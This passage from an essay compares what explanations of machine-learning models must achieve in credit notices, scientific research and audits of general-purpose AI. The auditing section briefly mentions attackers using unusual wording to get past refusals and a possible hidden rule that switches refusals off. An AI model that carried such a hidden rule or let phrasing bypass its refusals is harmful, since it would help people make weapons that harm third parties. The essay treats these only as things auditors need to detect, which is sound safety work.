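In their example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or to none would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

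The experiments produced odd results similar to the one for that loan. A model trained on another data set would have approved one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income had been at least 581 lower. A notice that gave "income" as the reason would have been accurate, but the applicant would naturally have tried to earn more. Saying that the income was too high would help, but fixing the model would be better, for instance by requiring that a higher income never counts against anyone.

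The reasons with the largest attributions may also not be the ones most worth checking for mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 points each to the short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. If the record overstated the applicant's use of credit, correcting it would remove 4 points, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

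Ranking each problem by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't fully solve this. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give no weight to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason not to use the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they don't propose a replacement.

### When actionable reasons help people game the score

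Actionable reasons can also help people game a score. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes how people may ask for higher credit limits or open new credit card accounts to reduce the share of available credit they use.

Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, modeled a related problem mathematically, in which applicants lie. The lender gains 1 for each repaid loan and loses 1 for each default. Refused applicants can follow the lender's advice and become better borrowers, or copy the details of a successful application. Advice makes copying easier because it describes an application that is only just good enough, and applicants share what they learn.

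Under these assumptions, the lender often does best by withholding advice from most or all refused applicants. This makes approval more costly to get, and the burden often falls most heavily on disadvantaged groups. When a third party paid part of the cost of following the advice, lenders offered it more often.

The lender in this model can't tell true applications from false ones. A real lender can often check debts and payment records, so it can give advice about those more safely. Checking doesn't help against the credit card trick, because the new accounts are real, so the lender has to make its scoring model rely less on inputs that are easy to change, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya. Columbia SIPA's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* says the trade-off between transparency and performance was small in that setting.

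To prevent gaming, an American lender can't withhold the principal reasons, but it can choose inputs that are harder to manipulate. It may also leave out exact thresholds, although this makes the reasons harder to act on.

How much an explanation should disclose depends on who is asking. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) considers an applicant for public benefits who is refused for three reasons but told only one. The applicant may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again, losing time and money. The paper recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there are others. But when a request to access a computer system is refused, a full list could help an attacker probe the rules.

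### Science: causes and surprises

A chemist might train a network to predict which materials conduct heat poorly, then study the network to find out why. A wrong explanation rarely harms anyone directly, but it can waste months of laboratory work or lead to a false claim in a journal. The chemist can often test the explanation by making a new material. Legal duties to explain matter much less in science than in credit.

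Causality matters more in science than for an alarm because scientists want to learn what would happen under new conditions. An explanation must meet a minimum standard for causality before the chemist publishes a mechanism, but not before she suggests one. Novelty also matters more, since an explanation that only repeats known chemistry adds little.

Survey evidence only weakly supports the case for novelty. Experts surveyed by Liao and colleagues rated novelty slightly higher for learning about a subject than on average, but it still ranked eleventh of the twelve properties in that context. However, the survey's applications did not include scientific research, where a new finding is often the purpose of the work.

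A network that outperforms older models may have found a shortcut, like the tint in the cancer images. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) therefore go too far in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* when they argue that such a network must have found some unknown knowledge, which interpretability can reveal.

A surprising explanation is a hypothesis to test. Suppose researchers collect 100 surprising patterns from a network, and only 5 reflect real mechanisms. An experiment that detects 80% of real mechanisms and wrongly confirms 5% of the other patterns will confirm about 4 real mechanisms and 5 false ones. Repeating the experiment independently on those nine would confirm about 3 of the real ones and probably none of the false ones. If the same flaw affected both experiments, the second would be much less useful.

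Before paying for an experiment, the researchers can run a deletion test and look for the pattern in another laboratory's data.

Scientists also have to treat exceptions differently from most users of AI. Ghiringhelli (2021), in *Interpretability of machine-learning models in physical sciences*, points out that most machine-learning methods neglect data points that don't fit the model. In physics, one such point may indicate a different mechanism or even new physics, but an average error can hide it. If a model is wrong by 5% on 499 materials and by 60% on one, its average error is only 5.1%. An engineer might reasonably accept that average for routine screening, but a scientist should check the odd measurement and then investigate the material.

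Ghiringhelli also wants scientific models to have a stated domain of applicability, meaning the conditions under which they work. Classical gravitation is very accurate within a well-understood domain, although general relativity covers more cases. Similarly, a simple equation that works for one class of materials can be more useful to a scientist than a network that covers every class slightly better. Scientists can therefore give up complete coverage for an explanation they understand, provided they state where that explanation stops working.

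Another of Ghiringhelli's aims is to judge a learned relationship by its consistency with existing knowledge. This conflicts with novelty, because researchers who rejected every explanation that didn't fit existing knowledge could use a network only to confirm it. It makes sense to demand more evidence for a result that contradicts a well-tested theory, but a successful experiment should count for more than the result's initial implausibility.

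### General-purpose AI: what auditors need

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in many fields. An auditor may have to judge whether such a model will reliably refuse to help people make weapons. If the auditor is wrong, the victims may be people who never used the model.

The auditor can test refusals directly by sending harmful requests. But attackers look for unusual wording that gets past the model, so a high refusal rate on harmful requests in ordinary wording does little to predict how the model will handle attackers' requests, which matter most. Evidence about what produces the refusals could show where to look for failures.

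Auditors need a fairly complete account of a model because they often want to establish that something is absent, such as a hidden rule that turns off refusals. Neither an explanation of one refusal nor an account of most of the model can establish this, since the rule might be in the part left unexplained. The expert survey supports this priority, as the experts rated faithfulness, translucence and completeness highest for auditing, and personalisation and novelty lowest. However, they were considering models that make decisions about individuals, so applying their ratings to general-purpose AI requires further argument.

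Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, because a probe that predicts refusals may rely on information the model doesn't use. But Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing some activations changes the refusal rate, the result covers only the tested conditions and may not hold for a new kind of attack. A change that would have made the model refuse one particular request applies only to that run, unless researchers also have a model of how the parts interact.

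Automatic descriptions of a model's internals need the same caution. Researchers often score a description by how well it predicts when a feature is active in new text. Joshi and colleagues note that this doesn't show what the feature causes, and they cite evidence that even random structure can get high scores. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart. An auditor who only reads outputs may similarly miss a difference that an intervention would reveal.

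Recent work makes fairly complete accounts seem more attainable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these results hold for other models, auditors could start from the neurons instead of first separating them into simpler features.

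That would still fall well short of a complete account. In a model with a million neurons, 10% is 100,000 neurons. A neuron's main function may not be its only one, and a list of functions doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce a refusal. For now, a realistic minimum standard is for a company to support each important claim about its model's internals with an intervention and to state how much of the model the account leaves out. Auditors can do without brevity and personalisation, but they still need tests of the model's behaviour.

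Policymakers have often been vague about what an explanation must achieve. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents and standards from the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that policies often relied on coarse notions of explanation, partly because there was no consensus on what makes an explanation valid. The review predates the final EU AI Act, so it is better evidence of early policy than of current law.

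### The tasks compared

In this table, "law" marks entries supported by a legal rule or its official interpretation, "evidence" marks entries supported by a study or survey, and "argument" marks entries based on reasoning about the task.

| Task | Needs a minimum standard | Matters next | Can count for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help diagnose disease from a scan | Reliability (law, through the device rules); transferability (argument) | Informativeness (evidence: one experiment with radiologists) | Causality (argument) |
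| Help choose a treatment | Causality and reliability (argument) | A basis that doctors can review (law, if the software is to be exempt from the device rules) | Speed, unless the decision is urgent (argument) |
| Explain a refused loan in the United States | Faithfulness, including every principal reason (law) | Actionability (argument; evidence that common methods often fail to provide it) | More than four reasons, and how each one counted (law) |
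| Learn from a scientific model | Causality, before publishing a mechanism (argument) | Novelty (argument; weak support from the expert survey) | Coverage of every case, if the limits are clear (argument) |
| Audit a general-purpose model | Faithfulness (evidence: expert ratings for other applications), tested by intervention (argument) | Completeness and translucence (evidence: the same ratings) | Personalisation and novelty (evidence: the same ratings) |
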